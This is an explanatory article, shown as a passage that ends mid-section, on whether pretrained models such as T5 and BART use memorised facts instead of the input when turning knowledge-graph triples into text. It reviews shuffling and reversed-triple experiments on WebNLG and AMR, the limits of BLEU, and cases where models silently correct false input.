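# Do pretrained language models use memorised facts instead of the input when turning knowledge graphs into text?

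## Knowledge graphs, pretrained models and three ways to rely on memory

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each link is recorded as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The triple (Italy, capital, Rome) records that Rome is the capital of Italy, and (Arrabbiata sauce, country, Italy) records that the sauce comes from Italy. Both triples contain Italy, so together they form a small graph linking the sauce to Rome. An object can also be a plain value, such as a date or a number. Researchers often take their triples from two public graphs: DBpedia, which draws on the structured parts of Wikipedia, and Wikidata, which anyone can edit.

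Triples are easy for computers to process, but people prefer sentences. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) mention chatbots, recommender systems and storytelling programs that store their information in graphs and have to present it to users in words. Verbalisation turns triples into fluent text, which should state every fact in the graph and nothing else. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) tests for this using a model that judges whether one passage follows from another. The text has an omission if any triple does not follow from it, and an addition or an error if it does not follow from all the triples together.

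Both checks compare the text with the graph, not with real-world facts. Faithfulness here means agreement with the input, so if a graph lists Milan as the capital of Italy, a faithful text must also name Milan.

### From a graph to a string

The models that researchers began to use for this task around 2020 read text, so someone first has to write the graph as a single string of labels. This is linearisation. With a marker in front of each part of a triple, the example becomes:

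HEAD Arrabbiata sauce RELATION country TAIL Italy HEAD Italy RELATION capital TAIL Rome

"Head" and "tail" are other names for subject and object. Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues used markers of this kind in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020). Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues still used them for both old and new models in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (October 2026).

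A text model has no separate component that represents which things the graph connects, so it has to recover the connections from the markers and the order of the labels. Some facts depend on the order alone. If "Italy" and "Rome" are swapped in the second triple, the string contains exactly the same words, but the graph now gives Italy as the capital of Rome.

### How pretraining leaves facts in the weights

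T5, from Google, and BART, from Facebook, are pretrained sequence-to-sequence models. An encoder reads the input string, and a decoder writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of an output y for an input x is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor depends on the input, the words already written and the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The formula doesn't set how much the input should count relative to what the model learned in training.

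The models are first pretrained on text, without graphs. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) trained T5 on about 750 gigabytes of English web text from April 2019. Their basic method removes 15% of the tokens in a passage, marks each gap with a placeholder, and trains the model to produce the missing tokens. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained the BART model on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and trained the model to reconstruct the original.

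A model can fill many of these gaps using grammar alone, but grammar doesn't help when the missing word is "Rome" in a sentence about the capital of Italy and the rest of the passage offers no clue. The model can still predict the word if its weights retain something from sentences about Italy seen earlier in training, so rewarding the right word also rewards storing the fact. Lewis and colleagues note that when the corruption destroys all information about the source, BART is equivalent to an ordinary language model, with only its weights and its own previous words to predict from.

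A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce without finding them in its input. In an early attempt to measure it, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned triples into sentences with a blank for the object and counted how often a model ranked the right word first. BERT-large, a model from the same period that also learned by filling gaps, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 Wikidata facts. Always guessing the relation's most frequent object would have been right for 22.0%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT-large was right 74.5% of the time, while guessing this way was right less than 2% of the time. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that the model may have learned only that certain names tend to occur together, and that caution still applies.

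That study did not test T5 or BART. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tests T5 more directly by having it answer questions with no text to consult (closed-book question answering). *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports less favourable results for BART, which had trouble both retaining details and answering questions about the details it had retained. Models of this generation had real but incomplete parametric knowledge, so they could rely on memory only for the facts they had stored.

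Fine-tuning then trains the model on linearised graphs paired with texts that people wrote for them, raising the probability of the human text given the graph. The model starts with whatever facts the pretrained weights hold. If the graphs are true, fine-tuning does little to discourage the use of those facts, because a model that copies "Rome" from the input and one that recalls it produce the same word, and training favours both equally. Fine-tuning can also add facts, since a model may remember the graphs and texts it trains on.

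Many recent systems skip fine-tuning and instead prompt a large language model with the triples, an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples. Such a model may still rely on memorised facts instead of the triples, and it has usually memorised far more facts than a smaller fine-tuned model.

### The WebNLG data, and what a BLEU score can show

Most experiments on the question use the WebNLG dataset or one modelled on it. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, which has 25,298 pairs of data and text built on 9,674 distinct sets of one to seven DBpedia triples. The sets cover 15 categories, including astronauts, airports, food and comics characters.

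Paid online workers wrote the texts, which do not come from Wikipedia. According to *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017), workers first wrote sentences for single triples, and others merged those sentences into longer texts. Five further workers then checked each merged text, and one of their questions was "Does the text contain all and only the information from the data?" A text was removed if at least three of them answered no on any one criterion. This process makes WebNLG useful here, because a model that adds facts cannot have learned to do so from many loosely matched examples.

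Half of the 2017 test set covers ten "seen" categories, which also occur in the training data, and the other half covers five "unseen" ones: athletes, artists, politicians, means of transport and celestial bodies. In the seen half, every relation and all but one of the 343 subjects also occur in the training or development data. In the unseen half, 108 of the 159 relations and 232 of the 238 subjects are new. But "unseen" refers only to the fine-tuning data. An unseen politician may well have a Wikipedia page, and the name may occur many times in T5's pretraining data. The 2020 edition of WebNLG moved the five categories into the training data and, according to *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers* (2020), divided its test set into seen categories, unseen entities and unseen categories.

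The usual score on WebNLG is BLEU, which measures how far the wording of an output overlaps with human reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. B is a penalty for outputs that are too short, and equals 1 when the output is long enough.

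The score can be higher for a false sentence than for a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Rome is the capital of Italy" and the output is "Italy is the capital of Rome". All six words match, as do three of the five two-word sequences, two of the four three-word sequences and one of the three four-word sequences, so the reversed fact scores 56. The correct sentence "Italy has Rome as its capital" scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and compare each output with up to three references, which softens the penalty for correct paraphrases but does not expose the reversal. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains that overlap scores weigh all parts of a text equally, so a small change that makes a fact wrong can have little effect on the score.

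A simple baseline labelled COPY reaches 37.18 BLEU on WebNLG in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (2022), while a fine-tuned T5-large reaches 58.57 on the 2017 test set in the experiments of Priyanka and colleagues. In the same experiments, BLEU and other reference-based scores had correlations of 0.06 to 0.36 with the faithfulness scores of an LLM judge, a large language model that checked each output against its graph. BLEU helps show whether a system writes roughly what a person would write, but it is very weak evidence about where the facts in the text came from.

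### Filling in, overriding and adding

"The model relies on memory" can mean at least three things, and a model might do one of them without the others.

Memory can fill in what the input leaves unclear. Suppose someone strips the markers from the example and shuffles the labels, so that the model receives only "Rome", "capital" and "Italy" in random order. The input no longer shows which is the capital of which. If the model still writes that Rome is the capital of Italy, it got the direction from something other than the input. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort in 2020. It would be good evidence of filling in if a model restored the true arrangement much more often than guessing would, but lost this ability when invented names replaced the real ones. Filling in is the least harmful of the three because the output doesn't contradict the input, and it can sometimes be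 useful.

Overriding is more serious. The input is clear, but the model writes what it has stored instead. This can happen when the input gives one fact and the model's parametric knowledge gives another, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave Llama 4 Scout a graph that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and it wrote 1620, the historical year. Such a replacement is called a silent correction if the text doesn't mention it.

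Evidence that a model overrides its input with memorised facts must meet two conditions. First, the output must contain the true value, because a third date, neither 2013 nor 1620, would be an ordinary mistake. Second, the model must depart from the input more often when graphs contain false values than when it is given true versions of the same graphs, because models also make mistakes on true inputs. Priyanka and colleagues found that T5-large sometimes reverses a relation or garbles a name on ordinary WebNLG data.

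Finally, a model can use memory to add details that are not in the input. From (Italy, language, Italian), it may write that Italian is the official language of Italy. This is true, but the graph doesn't mention official status. Priyanka and colleagues found this change from "language" to "official language" among the outputs they examined. The source of such an addition is hard to trace. It might be a stored fact about Italy or a stock phrase that the model would use for any country. It might also be an inference: *SPOR* (2024), a study of how such systems generalise, notes that an unsupported statement on WebNLG may be correctly inferred from known information but still breaks fidelity. The evidence for memory is strongest when the added detail is true, specific and impossible to work out from the triples.

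Even a perfect score on true graphs cannot show whether a model copies facts from the input or recalls them from memory. Given (Italy, capital, Rome), a model that uses the whole input and one that only recognises the names will both write that Rome is the capital of Italy. Kochelka and colleagues add that data from established benchmarks may have leaked into pretraining, so a model may already have seen the test graphs and texts. To distinguish copying from recall, an experimenter has to use inputs that contradict what the model has memorised, or facts that it has not memorised.

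The distinction matters in practice because databases contain many facts that a model's training text lacks or contradicts. A company's graph of its staff and suppliers is private, and a graph of a novel or a game describes fictional events. Public graphs are updated when a country gets a new president, but T5's training text ends in April 2019. Public graphs also contain errors, and Axelsson and Skantze note that some Wikidata triples may be wrong because of vandalism or honest mistakes.

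Silent corrections can be a problem even for that last group, where they arguably help the reader. A conflict with memory looks the same whether the database is wrong or just newer than the model, so a program that replaces the wrong capital with the right one may also replace this year's president with the previous one. Readers can't notice either change because they see a fluent sentence and not the triple behind it, and the people who maintain the database lose a chance to discover their error.

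## Scrambling the graph: T5 and BART in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues released their paper in 2020 and published the final version at a workshop in November 2021. They took up the question of memory because fine-tuned T5 and BART unexpectedly outperformed earlier systems for turning graphs into text. Many of the best of those systems had a special component that encoded which entities the graph connects, which T5 and BART lack. On the full WebNLG test set, T5-large scored 59.70 BLEU and BART-large 54.72, compared with 52.78 for the best earlier system without pretraining. Human raters also scored how clearly each text expressed its data on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave T5-large 6.63, BART-large 6.50 and the human-written texts 6.47, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

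A model could get such results by working out the connections from the order of the labels in the string. It could also treat the labels as a list of things to mention and connect them in whatever way seems most likely. The researchers tested how much the connections matter by destroying them and measuring how much worse the texts became.

### From triples to a bag of labels

For this test they used only T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, compared with 770 million for T5-large. They first replaced the markers for head, relation and tail with one neutral separator, so that a triple reads "• Italy • capital • Rome" and only the order shows that Italy is the subject. That change alone lowered the BLEU score by only about 2 to 4%. They then shuffled all the labels of a graph at random. The shuffled string still contains every label, but it no longer shows which entities belong to which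 relation, or which of them is the subject. Researchers call this kind of input a bag.

One copy of T5-small trained on ordered strings and another on shuffled strings, and each copy then took a test with the same kind of input. The shuffled model therefore had thousands of examples from which to learn how to turn a bag of labels into a sensible text. These are the BLEU scores:

| Dataset | Ordered labels | Shuffled labels | Relative drop |
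|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 63.41 | 61.54 | 2.9% |
| AGENDA | 19.86 | 19.08 | 3.9% |
| AMR | 36.83 | 15.56 | 57.8% |

On WebNLG, removing every connection in the graph lowered the score by less than two points. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that most of the success on knowledge graphs comes from the model's skill with language and not from encoding the graph. Petroni and colleagues had argued that pretrained models store facts, so Ribeiro and colleagues hypothesised that T5 might reconnect the labels correctly because it already has the facts in its weights.

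The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because BLEU may fall only slightly when a text attaches the right words to the wrong entities. The paper reports BLEU, a similar score based mainly on characters (chrF++) and some sample outputs, but it doesn't count how many facts the shuffled model restored. A drop of 2.9% could come from a model that gets nearly everything right or from one that makes quite a few mistakes in otherwise normal sentences.

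### Why the AMR score collapsed

The AMR dataset contains graphs of another sort. An abstract meaning representation, or AMR, records the meaning of a single sentence as a graph of who does what to whom. Its nodes are concepts and its edges are roles. In the graph for "The boy wants to go", the boy is the one who wants (a role with the label ARG0), going is what he wants (ARG1), and the boy is also the one who goes:

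(want :ARG0 boy :ARG1 (go :ARG0 boy))

A reader could probably still guess this sentence without the brackets and the order. "The dog chased the cat that bit the boy" is harder, because nobody can tell who bit whom from a bag containing a dog, a cat, a boy, a chase, a bite and some role labels.

According to the paper, AMR graphs are also more complicated in three ways. They are larger, with an average of 28.6 nodes (counting edges as nodes), against 6.8 for WebNLG and 10.5 for AGENDA. Their nodes have more neighbours, 2.2 on average against 1.7. Their nodes are also further apart, with an average of 7.5 steps between two nodes, against 2.4 in WebNLG. Each difference makes a scrambled graph harder to rebuild, regardless of what the model remembers.

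AMR's sentences are also less predictable than WebNLG's. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. Hoyle, Marasović and Smith (2021), in *Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the texts of each dataset and measured a perplexity of 21.1 for AMR and 9.2 for WebNLG. Because WebNLG's sentences follow familiar patterns, a model needs less information from the graph to produce text close to the reference.

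Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the contrast to stored facts, which should help a model with the capital of Italy but not with a one-off event such as a dog biting somebody. That is reasonable, but the contrast could have another cause. A model that had stored no facts about Italy, and had only learned what kind of entity each relation takes, would also do well on WebNLG and badly on AMR, because "capital" accepts only certain kinds of thing while AMR roles accept almost any concept.

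AGENDA makes the hypothesis look a little less likely. This dataset pairs the abstracts of papers from AI conferences with graphs that a program extracted from them. The entities are scientific terms, there are only seven relations, and the model also receives the paper's title and a list of all the entities. The connections describe what one particular paper did, such as which method it applied to which problem. T5 is much less likely to have stored those than the capital of Italy, yet shuffling lowered the score by only 0.78 points, probably because the graph mattered little even when ordered. The abstracts average 158 tokens and contain a great deal that the graphs leave out, so even the model given ordered graphs scored below 20. A small drop after shuffling can therefore occur even if the model makes little use of stored facts.

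### How much entity types can restore

The paper illustrates the test with a larger version of the arrabbiata sauce graph, from the WebNLG development data. One of its five triples links the sauce to Italy through the relation "country". The other four have Italy as their subject and give Rome as its capital, Sergio Mattarella as its leader, Italian as its language and "Italians" as its demonym, which is the name for the people of a place. After shuffling, the string starts with Rome, Italy, Italy, language, capital. Both versions of T5-small still wrote a text that states all five facts.

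What T5 has stored about Italy may not fully explain this, because the bag itself greatly narrows the possible triples. Each of the five relations needs a subject and an object, so there are ten slots for the bag's ten entity labels, five of which are "Italy". That allows 10!/5! = 30,240 arrangements. If no triple links an entity to itself, each triple must contain Italy exactly once, which leaves 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 arrangements.

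The types of the entities are enough to reconstruct the rest of the graph. A capital relation needs a country and a city, and Rome is the only city. The leader has to be a person, the demonym has to name a people, and the language has to be a language, which leaves the sauce for "country". The relations also determine the direction, since a country has a city as its capital and not the reverse. Only one arrangement fits, and it is the true one. This reasoning doesn't use the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy or that Mattarella leads it.

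The same method works for a country that doesn't exist. Suppose the bag contains "Velmora" five times, along with Port Sella, Velmorans, Velmoran language, Oren Tavish and tarrick stew. Most people could easily write the five sentences. They would need some general knowledge, such as what a capital is and what personal names look like, and a model presumably gets much of that from pretraining. But this general knowledge doesn't include facts about particular things, such as which city is the capital of a given country.

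Types aren't enough when two entities of the same kind could fill the same place. In another of the paper's examples, the bag holds the relations "capital", "currency" and, twice, "leader name". The entities are the United Kingdom three times, London twice, the pound sterling, Elizabeth II and Boris Johnson. London can't be only the capital, because it occurs twice, and a city is an odd subject for "currency". The most plausible original therefore has Elizabeth II as leader of the United Kingdom and Johnson as leader of London, where he was mayor until 2016. The shuffled T5-small wrote that both of them lead the country, which fits the types but loses the second link to London. This doesn't look like recall, because Johnson became prime minister in July 2019, three months after the date of T5's web text. A single example is weak evidence, but a model that mostly matches types would make this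 sort of mistake.

The results by graph size are consistent with this. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the ordered and shuffled models scored about the same on graphs with one triple. The difference between their scores grew with graph size, and on the larger graphs it was greater in the unseen categories. A single triple has only two possible directions, and the entity types usually show which is right. Larger graphs contain more people, places and dates that could be swapped with others of the same type. The researchers interpreted the results as a sign that T5 makes more use of the graph's structure when it has to.

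Research on BERT, the gap-filling model in the earlier recall tests, gives some support to the explanation from types. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) repeated those tests with a new set of facts in which every possible answer to a relation occurs equally often, so guessing a common answer no longer helps. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 16.5% of these facts, down from 30.4% on the original set. They also found that BERT does better when it first receives a worked example, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a sentence with a gap for Steve Jobs's birthplace, mostly because the example helps BERT identify the type of answer needed, in this case a place. Among candidates of the right type, the example moved the correct answer up or down the ranking at random.

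T5's task is easier than BERT's because the scrambled input already contains the right answers and the model only has to arrange them. The findings of Cao and colleagues therefore don't carry over directly, but they weaken the support that recall tests give the stored-facts hypothesis, since a model can give more correct answers without storing the individual facts any more reliably.

### Facts from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

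The model may also be relying on memorised fine-tuning data. The WebNLG scores for the shuffling test almost certainly come from seen categories, because T5-small with markers scored 65.05 on those and only 56.34 on the whole test set, and its score without markers was 63.41. Test graphs in the seen categories contain no new relations and almost no new subjects. If the shuffled model has trained on bags containing "Italy", "capital" and "Rome", each paired with a human text that names the capital correctly, it could reuse the phrase whenever the three labels appear together, even if it stored no facts in pretraining.

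If this happens, the gap should be wider in unseen categories, as it is, because facts from fine-tuning can't help there, while facts from pretraining still should. But the unseen categories also introduce new relations, and the model has to guess what types of entity these connect, so the wider gap doesn't prove that the model memorised training examples.

Separating these explanations would require bags whose types allow more than one pairing. Suppose a bag contains two countries, their two capitals and the relation "capital" twice. The types allow two pairings, and a model without the facts will pick the true one about half the time. If the fine-tuning data never mentions these countries and capitals, and the model still picks the true pairing in, say, 90% of such bags, the facts must come from pretraining. Bags with invented countries and cities would provide a baseline, which should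 stay near 50%. The experimenter would have to count correct pairings, because swapping the capitals barely changes the BLEU score.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran no such control. They also didn't train a model from scratch on shuffled graphs, which would have shown how well a model can do with the fine-tuning data alone. They later fed T5 reversed facts, and it silently corrected some of them. Those corrections are more direct evidence of stored facts than anything in the shuffling test. The shuffling test shows that T5 can do well on WebNLG without being told how the labels connect, but not whether it needs any particular stored fact to do so.

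### Changing the order but keeping the connections

Hoyle and colleagues pointed out that annotators tend to write down an AMR in the order of the words in the sentence, so shuffling its labels removes hints about word order as well as the graph's connections. The drop to 15.56 reflects both losses, so it doesn't measure how well T5 encodes a graph.

Their own experiment changes the order of a linearisation without losing information. For WebNLG they shuffled the order of the triples and left each triple intact, with its markers. For AMR they wrote out the same graph along a different route. The graph for "The boy wants to go" can also start from "go":

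(go :ARG0 (boy :ARG0-of want) :ARG1-of want)

The ending "-of" shows that the edge is reversed, so the meaning stays the same. The experiments used a milder scrambling, which rearranges the graph but keeps its original top node, and a fully random one. Neither should change the generated text much if the model has recovered the graph from the string.

Rearranging the input lowered the models' BLEU scores. T5-large, fine-tuned on AMRs in the usual order, scored 43.52 on that order, 33.27 on the milder rearrangement and 22.89 on the random one. On WebNLG, T5-base fell from 62.56 to 54.00 in the seen categories and from 44.73 to 39.23 in the unseen ones. The models had evidently learned to rely on the order of the input as well as the graph's connections. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a text that states the same facts in a different order is still faithful even though it matches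 the reference less well.

Reordering intact triples lowered T5-base's score on seen WebNLG categories by 14%, while completely scrambling the labels in the other study lowered T5-small's score by only 3%. The main reason is probably that this version of T5-small had been trained on shuffled input, while T5-base had not been trained on triples in an unusual order. When Hoyle and colleagues changed the order at every pass through the training data, most of the loss disappeared. T5-base then scored 62.55 on WebNLG's usual order and 59.40 on a random one. On AMR, T5-large scored 40.90 on the usual order and 39.80 on a random one.

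That last number helps interpret the shuffling test. On AMR, a T5 model trained on the task scores 39.80 when the order is random but the connections can be recovered, and 15.56 when the connections are gone. The models differ in size, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but T5-small scored 36.83 on ordered AMR labels, so size can't account for a gap this large. T5 can therefore read connections from a string when the text depends on them. Its small loss on scrambled WebNLG graphs reflects how easy those graphs are to guess more than any inability to use their structure.

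### Training models to repair graphs

Hoyle and colleagues then tried to strengthen this ability with graph denoising, in which a model learns to restore a damaged graph. They mixed this task into fine-tuning on AMR, so that about half the batches were graph-to-text examples and the other half were denoising examples. In one version, they hid 15% of the tokens in the linearised graph and trained the model to write out the original. They hid either tokens of any kind, only concepts, or only edge labels and brackets. In another version, the model received a rearranged graph and had to put it back into the usual order.

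With only 1,000 training examples, the gains were large. Averaged over five runs, the model scored 24.33 BLEU without repair tasks, 29.56 when it also learned to restore hidden concepts, and about 28.3 when it learned to undo a rearrangement. Hiding words in the reference sentences while leaving the graphs intact raised the score to 27.73. Extra practice with the sentences could therefore provide about two thirds of the best result's gain, and only the rest seems to require repairing the graph.

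With the full set of some 36,500 examples, most of the benefit disappeared. Restoring hidden concepts raised BLEU from 44.51 to 45.14, and the baseline's standard deviation across runs was 0.48. The researchers also checked meaning by using a program to parse each generated sentence back into an AMR and compare it with the input graph. The models scored 76.53 without the repair task and 76.52 with it. The researchers' explanation is that the model already learns what it needs to know about graphs from a large and varied training set.

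They did not report how many damaged graphs the model restored correctly, but they used its loss on the reordering task (the error that training minimises) as a measure of how well it had encoded each graph. When this loss was higher, the generated sentence tended to match the input less well, with a correlation of −0.35. The link remained after they accounted for sentence length, BLEU and the model's loss on the sentence itself. All these factors together explained only about 27% of the variation in the meaning score.

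Later work moved the repair tasks into a separate training stage. *Self-supervised Graph Masking Pre-training for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2022) trains T5-large on three graph-masking tasks before any fine-tuning, and marks every triple with the distance of its object from the root of the graph. The aim is to teach the model about graph structure without changing its architecture.

Hoyle and colleagues did not test whether a model that represents the graph better relies less on memorised facts. They applied denoising only to AMR, where there are few memorised facts to use, and none of their inputs contradicted what T5 might have memorised.

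Their manual check helps interpret reversed facts. They compared 100 outputs from a model that had learned to undo rearrangements with outputs from a baseline that had not. Both models were trained on the full data. The two were equally faithful in 73 cases, and neither added substantial information missing from the graph. In three cases the baseline swapped the arguments of a relation and the other model got them right; the opposite never happened. One of the three graphs described an investment yield that fell to 8.19% from 8.22%, and the baseline wrote that it "fell to 8.22 percent from 8.19 percent". No plausible stored fact would lead a model to write that, since a yield can't fall to a higher number.

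## Reversing true facts: when T5 wrote "Rome is the capital of Italy" anyway

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave T5-small inputs that contradict facts it may have memorised. They did this by swapping the subject and object of true triples, so that (Italy, capital, Rome) became (Rome, capital, Italy).

They tested both copies of T5-small from the shuffling test, one trained on ordered strings (the ordered model) and one trained on shuffled strings (the shuffled model).

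### Six false inputs

The paper prints six inputs with a reversed fact, two in the main text and four in an appendix. Two of the six also contain a true triple.

| Input | Ordered model | Shuffled model |
|---|---|---|
| (US, is part of, California), (California, capital, Sacramento) | Repeated: "California's capital is Sacramento and the United States is part of California." | Corrected: "California is part of the United States and its capital is Sacramento." |
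| (United States, is part of, Amarillo, Texas) | Corrected: "Amarillo, Texas is part of the United States." | Corrected: the same sentence |
| (Berlin, capital, Germany) | Repeated: "Berlin's capital is Germany." | Corrected: "Berlin is the capital of Germany." |
| (Rome, capital, Italy) | Repeated: "Rome's capital is Italy." | Corrected: "Rome is the capital of Italy." |
| (Leinster, is part of, Dublin) | Repeated: "Leinster is part of Dublin." | Repeated: the same sentence |
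| (Austin, capital, Texas), (Andrews County Airport, location, Texas) | Repeated: "The capital of Austin is Texas and Andrews County Airport is located in Texas." | Corrected: "Andrews County Airport is located in Texas where Austin is the capital." |

The ordered model repeated five of the six false facts and corrected one, while the shuffled model repeated one and corrected five. None of the corrected texts mentions that the input had reversed the fact, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the shuffled model "silently corrects" the claim about California.

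The paper also gives both models' outputs for the true versions of five of these inputs (all except Leinster), and both models stated every fact correctly. The ordered model wrote "Italy's capital is Rome" for (Italy, capital, Rome) and "Rome's capital is Italy" for the reverse. Because its output changed with the input, its five false sentences are unlikely to be random mistakes about direction.

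Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the ordered model "has learned a bit more to rely on the input graph structure". The two models' numbers don't measure the same thing, because the shuffled model had no way to tell that these facts were reversed. So although the difference is five to one, "a bit" may be less of an understatement than it seems.

### Why shuffled training removes the direction

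The triples (Germany, capital, Berlin) and (Berlin, capital, Germany) contain the same three labels. Three labels can appear in six orders, and random shuffling makes each order equally likely, whichever triple the labels came from. Call the true triple A, the reversed triple B and the shuffled string s. Bayes' rule gives the odds that s came from A rather than B:

P(A | s) / P(B | s) = [P(s | A) / P(s | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

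Both P(s | A) and P(s | B) are 1/6, so the first fraction on the right equals 1, leaving P(A) / P(B), the odds before seeing the string. The order of the labels therefore has no effect on the answer, and the best the model can do is write whichever direction is more likely in general. Since WebNLG's graphs are mostly true, that is nearly always the true direction.

If the training data contains (Germany, capital, Berlin), shuffling turns it into "Berlin, capital, Germany" about one time in six, but the paired text still names Berlin as the capital. The shuffled model is therefore trained to write "Berlin is the capital of Germany" from an input that looks false to a human reader.

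So the shuffled model's five corrections are cases of filling in, because it supplied a direction that it couldn't read from its input. They would count as overriding only if the model could tell the two triples apart and wrote the true one anyway. It can't tell any reversed triple from the original, because swapping the subject and object leaves the bag of labels unchanged. Replacing Rome with Milan would change the labels, so later tests that replace entities avoid this problem.

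The outputs fit this account. For Germany, Italy, California and Amarillo, the shuffled model wrote the same sentence for the true and the reversed input. For Texas, it began with Austin when the input was true and with the airport when it was reversed, but both texts state the same two facts. Label order can evidently affect the order of the sentence, but the model doesn't use it to decide which place is the capital.

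Leinster is the exception. The shuffled model wrote that Leinster is part of Dublin, which matches the input but is false, since Dublin is a city in the Irish province of Leinster. The model probably guessed the direction and got it wrong. Entity types determine the direction in the other pairs, but "is part of" can connect almost any two places, and a small model may have stored little about Leinster. Giving the model (Dublin, is part of, Leinster) would test this. If it again wrote that Leinster is part of Dublin, it would be ignoring the direction here too. The paper doesn't include that input.

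### Amarillo, the one clear override

In the ordered model's training data, the subject always came before the relation, so "United States, is part of, Amarillo, Texas" could only mean that the United States is part of Amarillo. The model still wrote that Amarillo is part of the United States. It also got the direction right on the true version, so this pair is what one would expect if something learned in training had overridden the input.

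This correction is more convincing than a correction of "capital" would have been, because the relation's name, "is part of", contains a verb and reads the same way in the graph as in English. The triple "Rome, capital, Italy" is false only because of the convention that the subject comes first, and a person who had never seen a knowledge graph might well read it as "Rome, the capital of Italy".

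It is less clear why the model overrode the input. It may have stored the fact that Amarillo is in the United States, or it may have learned the more general pattern that a town can be part of a country but not the reverse. The label "Amarillo, Texas" includes the name of the state, so the model could have recognised Amarillo as a place in the United States without having stored anything about it.

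The ordered model put Amarillo first and the country last, an order it could have learned during fine-tuning. For example, one training text in *web nlg*, a copy of WebNLG on the dataset and model sharing website Hugging Face, reads "Abilene, Texas is in the United States."

The human texts in WebNLG don't always follow the direction of the triple either. A lower-cased copy of the dataset on Hugging Face has three texts for (Appleton, is part of, Little Chute), two neighbouring places in Wisconsin. Two of the texts follow the triple, and the third makes Little Chute part of Appleton. Another part of that copy contains a triple that places Poaceae, the grass family, in the order commelinids. One writer turned this into "poaceae is the order of commelinids", reversing the roles. If T5-small trained on such pairs, the target text reversed the input in a few of its some 18,000 examples. So few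 probably had little effect, but they mean that fine-tuning didn't consistently teach the model to keep the triple's direction.

The California example makes the Amarillo correction harder to explain. "The United States is part of California" is just as absurd, and T5-small must have seen the true fact very often, yet the ordered model repeated the false one. Several differences between the inputs might matter: one uses the label "US" and the other "United States"; only one has a second triple, about California; and one names a state while the other names a town. Changing these one at a time would have been easy, but the paper reports only the two inputs.

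### Scrambled input for the ordered model

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave the ordered model a scrambled graph, which it had not been trained to handle. The original must have had four triples, linking Antwerp International Airport to Antwerp, Antwerp to Belgium, and Belgium to the German language and the politician Charles Michel. The shuffled string began with "German language", then "Antwerp" twice.

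Reading this string three labels at a time, as the ordered model's training would suggest, produces nonsense. The first triple would be (German language, Antwerp, Antwerp), with a city where the relation should be. The ordered model still wrote a sensible text that states three of the four facts correctly. It left out only that Antwerp is in Belgium, which the shuffled model included.

The researchers took this as a sign that facts the model had seen before "serve as a strong guide during text generation", even for a model trained on properly ordered graphs. They inferred that it relies more on its skill with language than on the structure of the graph. The example shows that this model can manage without a readable structure, but not that it ignores one when it is available. The five falsehoods it repeated suggest that it usually uses a readable structure.

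The scrambled graph is therefore another case of filling in, and the model could again have relied largely on entity types. The text keeps German as the language spoken in Belgium, although far more Belgians speak Dutch or French. A model writing down stored facts about Belgium would more likely have chosen one of those. The input determined which entities the text mentions, and the model's training helped determine how to connect them.

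On a second scrambled graph, about the United Kingdom, the ordered and shuffled models made the same mistake about Boris Johnson.

From these examples, Ribeiro and colleagues warned that pretrained models risk "parroting back training sentences while ignoring the input structure". The training data provides some evidence of parroting. The ordered model's text begins "Antwerp International Airport serves the city of Antwerp", and the Hugging Face copy of WebNLG contains that sentence word for word, apart from capital letters. The copy also contains the sentence that Andrews County Airport is located in Texas, and it includes "austin is the capital of texas" as one of the texts for the true triple. T5-small very likely trained on these sentences.

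The matching words don't prove that the model reproduced them from memory. The same dataset describes Appleton's airport with the phrase "serves the city of", so a model could learn the phrase and fill in any airport and city. But the overlap means these facts could have come from fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

### False facts that are also odd English

"Rome's capital is Italy" is false, but it is also a strange sentence. A model might fail to generate it because it has memorised that Rome is the capital of Italy, or because sentences of that form were rare in its training data.

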